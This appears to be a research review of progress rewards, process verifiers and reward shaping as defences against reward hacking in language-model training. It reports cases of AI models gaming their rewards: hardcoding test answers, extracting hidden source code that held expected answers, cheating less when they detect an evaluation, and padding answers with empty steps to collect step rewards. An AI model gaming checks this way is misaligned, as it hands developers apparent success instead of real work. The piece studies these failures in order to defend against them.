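# Progress rewards and automated process verifiers as defences against reward hacking in language-model training

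## Reward hacking and rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Its best-known problem is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in ways that do not serve the reward's intended goal.

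One proposed defence is to grade single steps as well as finished answers. Each step is rewarded according to how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly, a quantity known as progress. Automatically trained models, called process verifiers, estimate progress at scale. The method has shown good results in making training faster, but its effectiveness against reward hacking is less settled.

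### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For problems that take reasoning, it is easier to work with larger units. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known paper on progress rewards, treats each line of a mathematical solution as one step. The problem and all the steps so far make up the prefix. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the next step is the action, and the model is the policy, which gives every possible next step a probability that depends on the prefix. Only the model's choice of step is random, because adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of the field, treats every token as an action, but the structure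 is the same.

Training goes in rounds. The policy writes several answers to a problem, and an outcome check decides which of them count as correct. In mathematics the check can be a comparison of the final answer with a stored one, and in programming a suite of tests. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters along the policy gradient, which Ronald Williams derived in 1992:

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\bigl(G_h - b(s_h)\bigr)\right]$$

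Here $J$ is the average reward that the policy $\pi$ earns, and the expectation is over problems and answers sampled from the policy. $s_h$ is the prefix before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step itself. $\nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that step more likely. $G_h$ is the return, the total reward that training credits to the step, usually its own reward plus all later ones. $b(s_h)$ is the baseline, a reference level that depends on the prefix but not on the step. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged and, with a sensible choice, makes single updates less noisy. The bracket sets the size and sign of the move, so a step becomes more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

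Suppose a model solves a problem three times in ten, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a baseline of 0.3, every step of a correct answer gets a weight of 0.7, and every step of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.3.

### What reward hacking is

Training almost never maximises exactly what its designers care about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as $r^*$ and the reward in use as $\tilde r$, a proxy that people build from human ratings, other models' judgements or automatic checks. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ and a worse $r^*$. Wang and colleagues also give a stricter definition from Skalse and others, which requires that optimising the proxy lower the expected true reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking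 in Language Model Agents*, follow the looser everyday usage and count as reward hacking any exploitation of a misspecified objective that achieves high reward without satisfying the intended goal. The difference matters for rewards on single steps, because a model that pads its solutions with harmless filler may be hacking in the loose sense even if it solves as many problems as before.

The plainest examples of reward hacking come from programming. If a model is asked to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number, and the tests check only the fifth, tenth and twentieth primes, the function can pass by storing 11, 29 and 71 and returning the matching one, without computing any primes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark for detecting this kind of hardcoding, as well as edits to the test files themselves.

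Frontier models still cheat. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate cheat. Rates now differ widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian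 news report. Low rates need careful interpretation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment from 34% to 7% by adding a line that announced a benchmark of agent behaviour.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the credit problem

An outcome reward comes once, for the final result, whereas a process reward comes after a single step. Pan and colleagues write the outcome reward as zero at every position except the last, and they attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to this sparsity.

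Suppose the model that solves a problem three times in ten writes a twelve-line solution whose only original fault is a sign error in line nine. All twelve lines get −0.3, including the eight sound lines before the error. In another attempt, a muddled line happens to do no damage, the answer comes out right, and the muddled line gets 0.7. Much of this evens out over many samples, because sound lines appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. The outcome reward therefore favours the steps that help the model on average, but it needs many samples to do so. Hard problems need especially many, because almost every attempt contains an error somewhere and another failed attempt therefore carries little information.

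If a bad step does not change the chance of passing the check, the outcome reward does not penalise it, however many samples the developer takes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In those levels, running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin.

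Process rewards may help with both problems. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical comparison of process and outcome supervision, gives the usual reasons for using them: step-by-step feedback can pinpoint the bad step, and it can correct a model that goes wrong midway but still reaches the right answer. A person or a model has to score the steps. A model that does this is called a process verifier or, in much of the literature, a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model (ORM) instead predicts whether a finished answer is correct.

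A model can also exploit a process reward by adding filler steps, which don't change its chance of success. Under an outcome reward, these steps add nothing to the model's reward on average. But when a verifier rewards each step that looks sound, the model can increase its total reward by adding filler.

### The origins of process supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The kind of supervision made little difference to how often the final answers were right. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong.

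However, the models differed in how often they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of those from a model trained on final answers and 3.8% of those from a model trained with human labels on each step. In one problem, a man named Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers calculated six masks a day, wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and reached the correct total of twelve for two days.

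The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if only errors that both raters marked count, and rises to 22.8% if either rater's mark is enough. In addition, the model with step labels had first imitated human solutions, while the other had started from five worked examples in its prompt. A third model, which imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers only, had wrong steps in 3.7% of its correct answers. All three used a reward model to pick among 96 sampled solutions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the human solutions rather than from step rewards during reinforcement learning.

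Uesato and colleagues also gave a safety argument that did not depend on these measurements. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the users adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage the manipulation.

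The next year, OpenAI researchers scaled up the human labelling in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process verifier trained on these labels then chose the best of many solutions to each test problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

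Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but their experiments did not test whether it reduces reward hacking. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the verifier only to choose among its outputs, so no model could learn what the verifier would wrongly approve. Choosing the top solution among a thousand can exploit a verifier's errors to some extent, but reinforcement learning can exploit them far more because it keeps changing the model to raise its score.

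The labels were also expensive. Later groups replaced the human judges by having a model complete the solution many times from a given prefix and counting how often it succeeded. Setlur and colleagues reported that verifiers built this way had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. They instead rewarded each step for how much it changed the chance of success, rather than for the chance itself, and measured the change with a model other than the one in training. Reinforcement learning then needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards.

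### The argument in four premises

Setlur and colleagues recommend progress rewards mainly because models learn faster from them. The argument that these rewards also defend against reward hacking is reconstructed from several works. It needs four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Much hacking of process rewards comes from steps that score without advancing the solution. Lightman and colleagues met a mild version of this with human judges. In their first round of labelling, each solution continued from a step that the labeller had marked positive, or from a neutral one if there was none. Many solutions sank into long runs of neutral steps, each of them reasonable and none of them getting much closer to an answer. No training against a reward was going on, so the episode shows only that step-by-step approval and progress can come apart.

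2. A progress reward pays such steps nothing. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a step that restates the question. A strong model can solve the problem equally well before and after the restatement, so the change in its chance of success is zero, whereas a reward equal to the chance of success would pay the restatement handsomely. They use the example for a different purpose, to warn that a very strong model sees almost no difference between any two steps. Nor do they regard filler as a vice. In their view a model may need trivial or repetitive steps on the way to discovering an answer.

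3. Automated verifiers can estimate progress accurately enough, even while a model is training against them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which proposes programmed checks on each step instead, objects that a process verifier is a learned model and so brings back the "gameability and opacity" that checked outcomes had removed. Pan and colleagues describe how this can happen: as training changes the policy, it reaches prefixes further and further from those on which the verifier learned, and the verifier has to extrapolate. Progress is a demanding thing to estimate in any case. It is a difference between two chances of success, often a small one, and the errors in both can enter into it.

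4. The outcome that defines progress is the outcome that the developers want. In the METR case, a model that has just found the expected answer in hidden source code has raised its chance of passing the check, perhaps to near certainty. An accurate progress verifier would pay that step very well. Developers can add a monitor that looks for cheating, though training against a monitor has problems of its own. The argument of Uesato and colleagues about manipulation is no help here either, because it assumes that people judge the action apart from its results, and a progress reward comes from the results.

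## Correctness, chance of success and progress as step rewards

Whether a progress reward gives no credit for filler depends on what the reward measures. A verifier can score a step by whether it is correct, by how likely the solution is to succeed after it, or by how much the step changed that likelihood. Papers call all three kinds of verifier "process reward models". Their scores mostly agree on easy problems but differ on some of the steps that a model might learn to exploit.

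### Definitions

Strictly, a step's correctness depends only on the step and what comes before it, but in practice researchers also ask human labellers to consider where the solution is heading. Uesato and colleagues asked their raters to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers counted all earlier steps as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the position of the first error, because it can be unclear what "correct" means for later steps. Lightman and colleagues reserved the neutral label for steps that were correct, reasonable and easy to check, and the positive label for steps that also moved towards a solution.

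Chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and write it as $\mu$. It can be the policy itself or another model. If the solution so far is the prefix $s$ and the next step is $a$, the chance of success after the step is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \Pr\left(\text{the answer passes the outcome check} \mid s,\ a,\ \text{and } \mu \text{ writes the rest}\right)$$

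The chance of success before the step is the average of this quantity over the steps that the prover might take itself:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_{a} \mu(a \mid s)\, Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Developers can estimate both numbers from sampled completions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the chance of success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which forecasts future success.

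Progress is the difference between the chance of success after the step and before it:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

A step that lowers the prover's chance of success from 60% to 55% has a progress of −0.05. If the prover chooses the steps, progress averages zero at every prefix, because $V^{\mu}$ is the average of $Q^{\mu}$ over the prover's own steps. If a different policy chooses them, the average can be positive or negative. Over a whole solution, the expected total is negative whenever that policy is less likely than the prover to solve the problem.

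### Judging the step or judging the position

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference between chance of success and progress with beam search, which searches for a good answer without further training. It keeps a fixed number of prefixes, two in their example, samples several next steps from each, and keeps the best results. The first prefix has a 0.60 chance of success, and three sampled steps take it to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. The second has a 0.30 chance, and its three steps take it to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25.

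A search that ranks steps by chance of success keeps those at 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first prefix. It therefore keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20. Setlur and colleagues propose ranking steps by the chance of success plus $\alpha$ times progress. In this example, any $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 2 makes the search keep the steps at 0.70 and 0.50, one from each prefix.

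Ranking by chance of success is not clearly a mistake here. If the model had to finish from one of the two disputed positions, the one with a 0.55 chance of success would be a better choice than the one with 0.50. The argument for keeping the 0.50 position is that it helps exploration, since the search has room for only two prefixes and it's risky for both to share the same beginning. Setlur and colleagues accept that the problem disappears if the search can keep an unlimited number of prefixes.

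The case for rewarding progress is more direct in training. The step that led to 0.55 scores high because of the steps before it, so a reward equal to the chance of success gives it credit for those earlier steps.

### Hard cases

The table shows where the measures disagree, using a problem from an illustration by Setlur and colleagues. The problem is to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, and the answer is x = 1 and y = 7. The table gives invented scores for five possible next steps under two imaginary provers. Before the step, the ordinary prover has a 0.40 chance of solving the problem and the strong prover has a 0.95 chance.

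| Next step | Correct? | Ordinary prover: chance after | Ordinary prover: progress | Strong prover: chance after | Strong prover: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need x and y that satisfy both equations." | Yes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "49 is a square number." | Yes | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "Adding the equations gives 10x + 9y = 25." | No | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| "If x = 2, the first equation gives y = 17/3, but then 7x + 6y is 48, not 49." | Yes | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
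| "So x = 1 and y = 7," with no working | True but unsupported | 1.00 | +0.60 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

*All scores are invented for illustration.*

The restatement receives a reward under both correctness and chance of success, but none under progress. The remark about square numbers receives similar rewards, with a small reduction under the ordinary prover because the remark might send the solution off course.

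A progress reward of zero does not necessarily discourage a step, though. Training favours steps that score better than the alternatives, and a weak policy's usual step may well have negative progress. If most of its attempts at algebra introduce errors, restating the question, which makes no progress, is one of its better options. Some developers penalise such steps outright. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a language model to classify the steps of correct solutions as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error, and only the useful steps add to the reward.

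The false equation comes from Setlur and colleagues' illustration, in which a very capable prover notices that the equation looks wrong and still reaches the right answer, whereas a weaker one builds on it and ends with x = 3 and y = −1. Progress measured with the strong prover therefore barely falls at the mistake, and the choice of prover determines whether the error lowers the reward.

Trying x = 2 is a useful dead end because it rules out a value and shows that the total is off by only one, which makes x = 1 a natural next try. Lightman and colleagues print a real example in which a model looks for an odd number t with a certain property. It tries one value that fails, finds a second that leads to t = 4, rejects that because 4 is even, and then works out from there how to reach the right answer, 17. Their verifier accepted every step. A dead end can score well on both correctness and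 progress, as long as the model truthfully reports that the attempt failed.

The bare guess is the hardest case for the argument that progress rewards resist hacking, because it contains no reasoning yet earns 0.60 under the ordinary prover, more than any other step in the table. A reward for correctness doesn't automatically reject the guess either, since stating the right answer is not a mistake by Uesato and colleagues' definition. To reject it, a grader must also require a justification.

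A wrong guess that ends the solution cuts the chance of success from 0.40 to zero, so the step earns −0.40. A policy that guesses correctly with probability $p$ therefore earns $p - 0.40$ on average, which is positive only if guessing works more often than the prover does. On many problems it won't. But suppose that the answer to a hard problem is likely to be a small whole number, and that the policy guesses it 30% of the time while the prover solves the problem only 10% of the time. Guessing then earns 0.20 on average. So the second premise of the argument, that progress rewards give nothing for steps that don't advance the solution, holds for steps that leave the chance of success unchanged, but not for shortcuts that raise it.

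### The "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" experiment

Setlur and colleagues encountered the restatement problem in actual training. They recommend $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$ as the reward for a step. The first term is the policy's own chance of success, which carries the outcome reward, and the second is progress under the prover. When they used $Q^{\pi} + \alpha Q^{\mu}$ instead, the policy learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". They saw similar behaviour across multiple training runs.

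They print four of these answers. In each one the model announces the rephrasing, says in capital letters what it needs to find, and then attempts a solution. Three of the four are wrong:

- Asked how many ways a club of 25 can choose a committee of four, the model writes down the right formula but gives 104,005 instead of 12,650.
- It gives a triangle's area as 48 instead of 52.
- It evaluates a short algebraic expression as −2 instead of −12.
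- It correctly gives the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n as 5n + 10.

The paper's main text describes policies that only rephrase the question and fail to solve it, a stronger claim than these samples support. The appendix gives no accuracy figure for the runs, so it is hard to tell how much the rephrasing hurt accuracy.

The step scored well because a strong prover's chance of success is close to 1 both before and after it, as with the restatement in the table. A reward of $Q^{\mu}$ therefore gives the step almost the maximum, while a reward for progress gives it about zero.

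It is harder to see why the policy got stuck. Setlur and colleagues point out that a correct answer would have earned even more, so the reward did not actually favour rephrasing over solving. In fact, the two rewards rank the possible next steps identically. Rearranging the definition of progress gives

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = V^{\mu}(s) + A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The rewards therefore differ by $\alpha V^{\mu}(s)$, which is the same for every step that the policy could take from a given prefix. In the idealised update that Setlur and colleagues analyse, the policy changes as follows, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate:

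$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\gamma\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Replacing $Q^{\mu}$ with $A^{\mu}$ divides the weight of every possible step by the same number, $\exp(\gamma \alpha V^{\mu}(s))$. The probabilities still have to add up to one, so the common factor drops out and the new policy is exactly the same. (This relies on crediting each step with its own process reward only, and not with those of later steps.)

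Training samples only a few of the possible steps and makes each more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose the prover's chance of success is close to 1 whatever the policy does, and the policy happens to sample a rephrasing. The rephrasing gets a large positive reward and becomes more likely, even if the steps the policy did not sample would have scored better. The policy then samples it more often, which reinforces it further. The effect of the bonus that all steps share cancels out on average over the samples the policy might have drawn, but a single training run can drift a long way. Subtracting $V^{\mu}(s)$ removes the bonus and the noise it adds, which is why Setlur and colleagues describe the benefit of progress as variance reduction.

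Noise may be only part of the explanation. $V^{\mu}(s)$ works here as a baseline in the policy gradient. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) finds that baselines that produce the same variance still lead to different behaviour. A low baseline reinforces almost any action the policy tries, so the policy can quickly settle on a poor one. A higher baseline makes it keep trying alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites preliminary evidence that this effect matters more than variance. The rephrasing habit looks like the result of settling too early, although Setlur and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

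This weakens the experiment as evidence about reward hacking. The policy collected reward for a useless step, which counts as hacking in a loose sense, but the fault lay in how training handled the reward. A developer could in principle fix it by keeping $Q^{\mu}$ and subtracting a good baseline, which a progress reward already includes.

### How well chance and progress find errors

If chance of success and progress tracked correctness closely, it would matter less which of the three a verifier measured. In theory they can. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that the chance of success rises along a run of correct steps and falls along a run of wrong ones. The first wrong step also changes the chance of success much more than the first correct step does.

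Uesato and colleagues found something similar on grade-school problems when they trained a verifier to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human labels of correctness 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer itself, and they warn that the result may be specific to this kind of problem.

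On harder mathematics, the measures give different results. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on several kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a verifier finds the first wrong step in a solution. A verifier trained on 860,000 examples labelled by sampled completions scored 40.1 out of 100, while one trained on 264,000 examples labelled by people scored 56.5. When the same verifiers had to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the one trained on completion-based labels did slightly better, picking a correct solution 65.9% of the time, against 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in error-finding to the model that completes the solutions, which sometimes reaches right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones.

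Progress may be the better guide to errors. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A common rule labels a step good if any sampled completion from it succeeds, so it will usually label both of these good. Xiong and colleagues trained some judges on labels from this rule and others on labels that combined chance of success with progress. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the ProcessBench score was 53.8 for the common rule and 61.9 for the labels that included progress. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including progress gave no gain (36.1 for the common rule and 34.8 with progress).

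The comparison is a little unfair to chance of success. The common rule requires only one success in 16 completions, which discards most of the information in the estimate, so some of the improvement may come from a less crude label.

### Valid steps or useful steps

The definitions reflect a disagreement about what process rewards are for. Lightman and colleagues want to reward reasoning that people endorse, while Setlur and colleagues want to reward any step that helps the model reach a correct final answer, even if the step is incorrect.

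The two positions are closer than they sound, because Lightman and colleagues' positive label already required some progress towards a solution. Their treatment of neutral steps, which were correct but made no progress, also made little difference. Their verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when neutral steps counted as good, and for 77.4% when they counted as bad. However, no model was being trained against the verifier, so none was rewarded for producing many neutral steps.

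The best argument for rewarding valid steps is that if every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true, so no answer key is needed. Rewarding chance of success requires an outcome check, and many proofs have no final answer to match. In some cases, software can also check validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

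Sound reasoning also seems to make it easier to tell when an answer is wrong. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of questions on which the verifier was least confident. This cut the error rate about fivefold for a model trained to imitate human solutions, but only threefold for one that was trained on final answers and made more reasoning errors. They also expect judging the process to be more valuable in some other domains than in mathematics, where a false step usually spoils the answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, for example, may well get higher ratings for it.

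Rewarding steps for being valid also has weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a verifier rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Valid steps are also easy to produce. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward came from the average correctness of the steps, and models responded by splitting simple operations into many tiny ones.

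The best argument for rewarding useful steps is that usefulness, measured as progress, depends only on how often the prover succeeds, not on anyone's opinion of the step. Judging usefulness by reading the step is much less reliable. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for information, compares its automatic step labels with a frontier model's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful new information, and 0.82 for steps that gave an answer. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the lower figure is rough.

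There is also evidence that a model can learn from flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check solutions from three other models that had reached the correct answer, and it found guesses, logical leaps or other faults in 20–40% of them. These faults were most common on problems that a model was just starting to solve. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its correct answers still came from flawed solutions. Treating those solutions as failures slowed early gains but later led to better results on competition problems.

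Ding and colleagues therefore built a reward whose effect changes as the model improves. A correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer earns −1. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. A correct answer with flawed reasoning becomes more likely while most attempts fail and the average is below zero, but less likely once most attempts succeed and the average is above zero. A progress reward alone cannot produce this change, because it never treats a shortcut to the right answer as a flaw.

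## How step rewards add up over a whole answer

Training usually credits a step with later rewards as well as its own, so what a model learns also depends on how step rewards add up over a whole answer. The same step scores can give filler a large reward or none, depending on how the training algorithm combines them.

### Riding in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent whenever it headed towards the goal and did not penalise it for turning away. The agent rode in circles of 20–50 metres radius around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

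Klassen (2016) illustrates the fault with a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle stands on a track with four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the track loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so rolling forward and back earns 1 point. A bicycle that does this for long enough collects more than 100 points without reaching the goal.

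The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every backward move. Rolling forward then earns 2 points and rolling back loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

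$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On Klassen's track, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The general formula also multiplies $\Phi(s')$ by a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all language-model training sets this factor to 1, so we can leave it out here.

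### The telescoping sum and its conditions

An answer with $H$ steps passes through the prefixes $s_1, \dots, s_{H+1}$, where $s_1$ is the problem alone and $s_{H+1}$ is the finished answer. Over the whole answer, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bigl[\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\bigr] = \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Detours therefore add nothing to the total, which depends only on where the answer starts and ends.

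The starting term $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for every answer to a given problem, so it cannot affect which answer is best, but the end term can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending scores 1,000 and the second, which is better, scores only 110. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if the same state has a different potential elsewhere. The shaped total is then the original total minus a constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

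Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential differences to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The potential must depend only on the state, and the shaping reward must include losses as well as gains. Without discounting, episodes must also be certain to end, with a potential of zero at the end. Klassen notes that the same algebra works for any policy, so near-best policies stay near-best too. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

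*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct, and even if it changes during training. So in principle, even a process verifier full of mistakes cannot make a bad policy optimal if its scores enter training as differences in a potential that ends at zero. But the guarantee also limits what shaping can do for safety, because if cheating is the best way to pass the outcome check, it is still the best policy after shaping.

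Shaping can still affect how quickly a model learns, even though it leaves the goal unchanged. Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that estimate the value of each action, adding shaping rewards has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates.

Yang and colleagues warn that each added shaping term gives the policy another way to exploit the reward. That is true of most added rewards. Potential-based shaping is the exception, because a theorem shows that it leaves the best policies unchanged. But the theorem covers only the best policies, and a training run of limited length may stop at some other policy.

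### Progress as a potential difference

Since a prefix and a step together determine the next prefix, the prover's chance of success after a step is simply its chance at that next prefix. Progress is therefore a potential difference:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

Klassen's slides suggest why this is a sensible potential. If each state's potential equals the best policy's return from that state, the best possible shaped return is zero from every state, which makes learning easy. The prover's chance of success stands in for the best policy's return.

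A finished answer's chance of success is 1 if it passes the outcome check and 0 if it fails, so the end potential is not always zero, but this does no harm here. Suppose the prover starts with a 0.3 chance of solving the problem. The progress rewards then add up to 0.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one, however many steps it has. An outcome reward with a baseline of 0.3 gives the same totals, so adding the progress rewards to the outcome reward only makes the outcome count for more.

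From any step $h$ onwards, accurate progress rewards also add up to the outcome minus $V^{\mu}(s_h)$. An algorithm that credits each step with this sum therefore uses an outcome reward with a baseline, and its average update points in the same direction as it would without the baseline. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress, measured with a second model. Later rewards never cancel that credit, so their training is not plain potential-based shaping.

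A learned verifier's score for a finished answer may differ from the outcome, so the end term needs more care. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score of the model's reasoning as the potential and sets it to zero for the bare question. The differences between successive scores then add up to the score of the finished reasoning, which varies from answer to answer. Whether the best policy stays the same depends on how that score is combined with the check on the final answer.

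Practical training also departs from the theorem in other ways. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, tests whether the model can answer correctly before and after a tool call and rewards the difference. *TACO* proves invariance for rewards of this form. But the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers and applies them to whole answers, and the test only approximates the chance of success. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound and does not claim that the guarantee covers the full training process.

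### Paying for every step

A language model can add filler to collect more step rewards, although it can never return to an earlier prefix because each step makes the text longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that repeated bonuses for single steps can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate in this way, but it may still change which episode is preferred.

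In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They added a process verifier's raw scores to the reward for a correct final answer, which they call the success reward. The answers grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. Many steps were short and had no real content, and eventually some were just one word or an emoji.

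In one published example, the model has to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It writes "Understand pattern", which scores 0.98, then "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96), "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94) and "Solve" (0.93). None of these steps contains any mathematics. Much later, the steps "ready" and "nothing" still score 0.12 and 0.13. In these experiments a correct answer earned 5 points and each step at most 1, so six well-scored empty steps could earn more than a correct answer. The total return for this example is 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

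The verifier's training labels help explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues followed the common rule of labelling a step correct if at least one completion from it succeeds, and they used eight completions per step. An empty step is therefore labelled correct whenever the model completing the solution can still solve the problem after it.

The damage to accuracy was large. The table gives results on the MATH benchmark when the model always chooses the most likely next token.

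| Reward in training | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 |
| Success reward and outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Success reward and raw process scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 |
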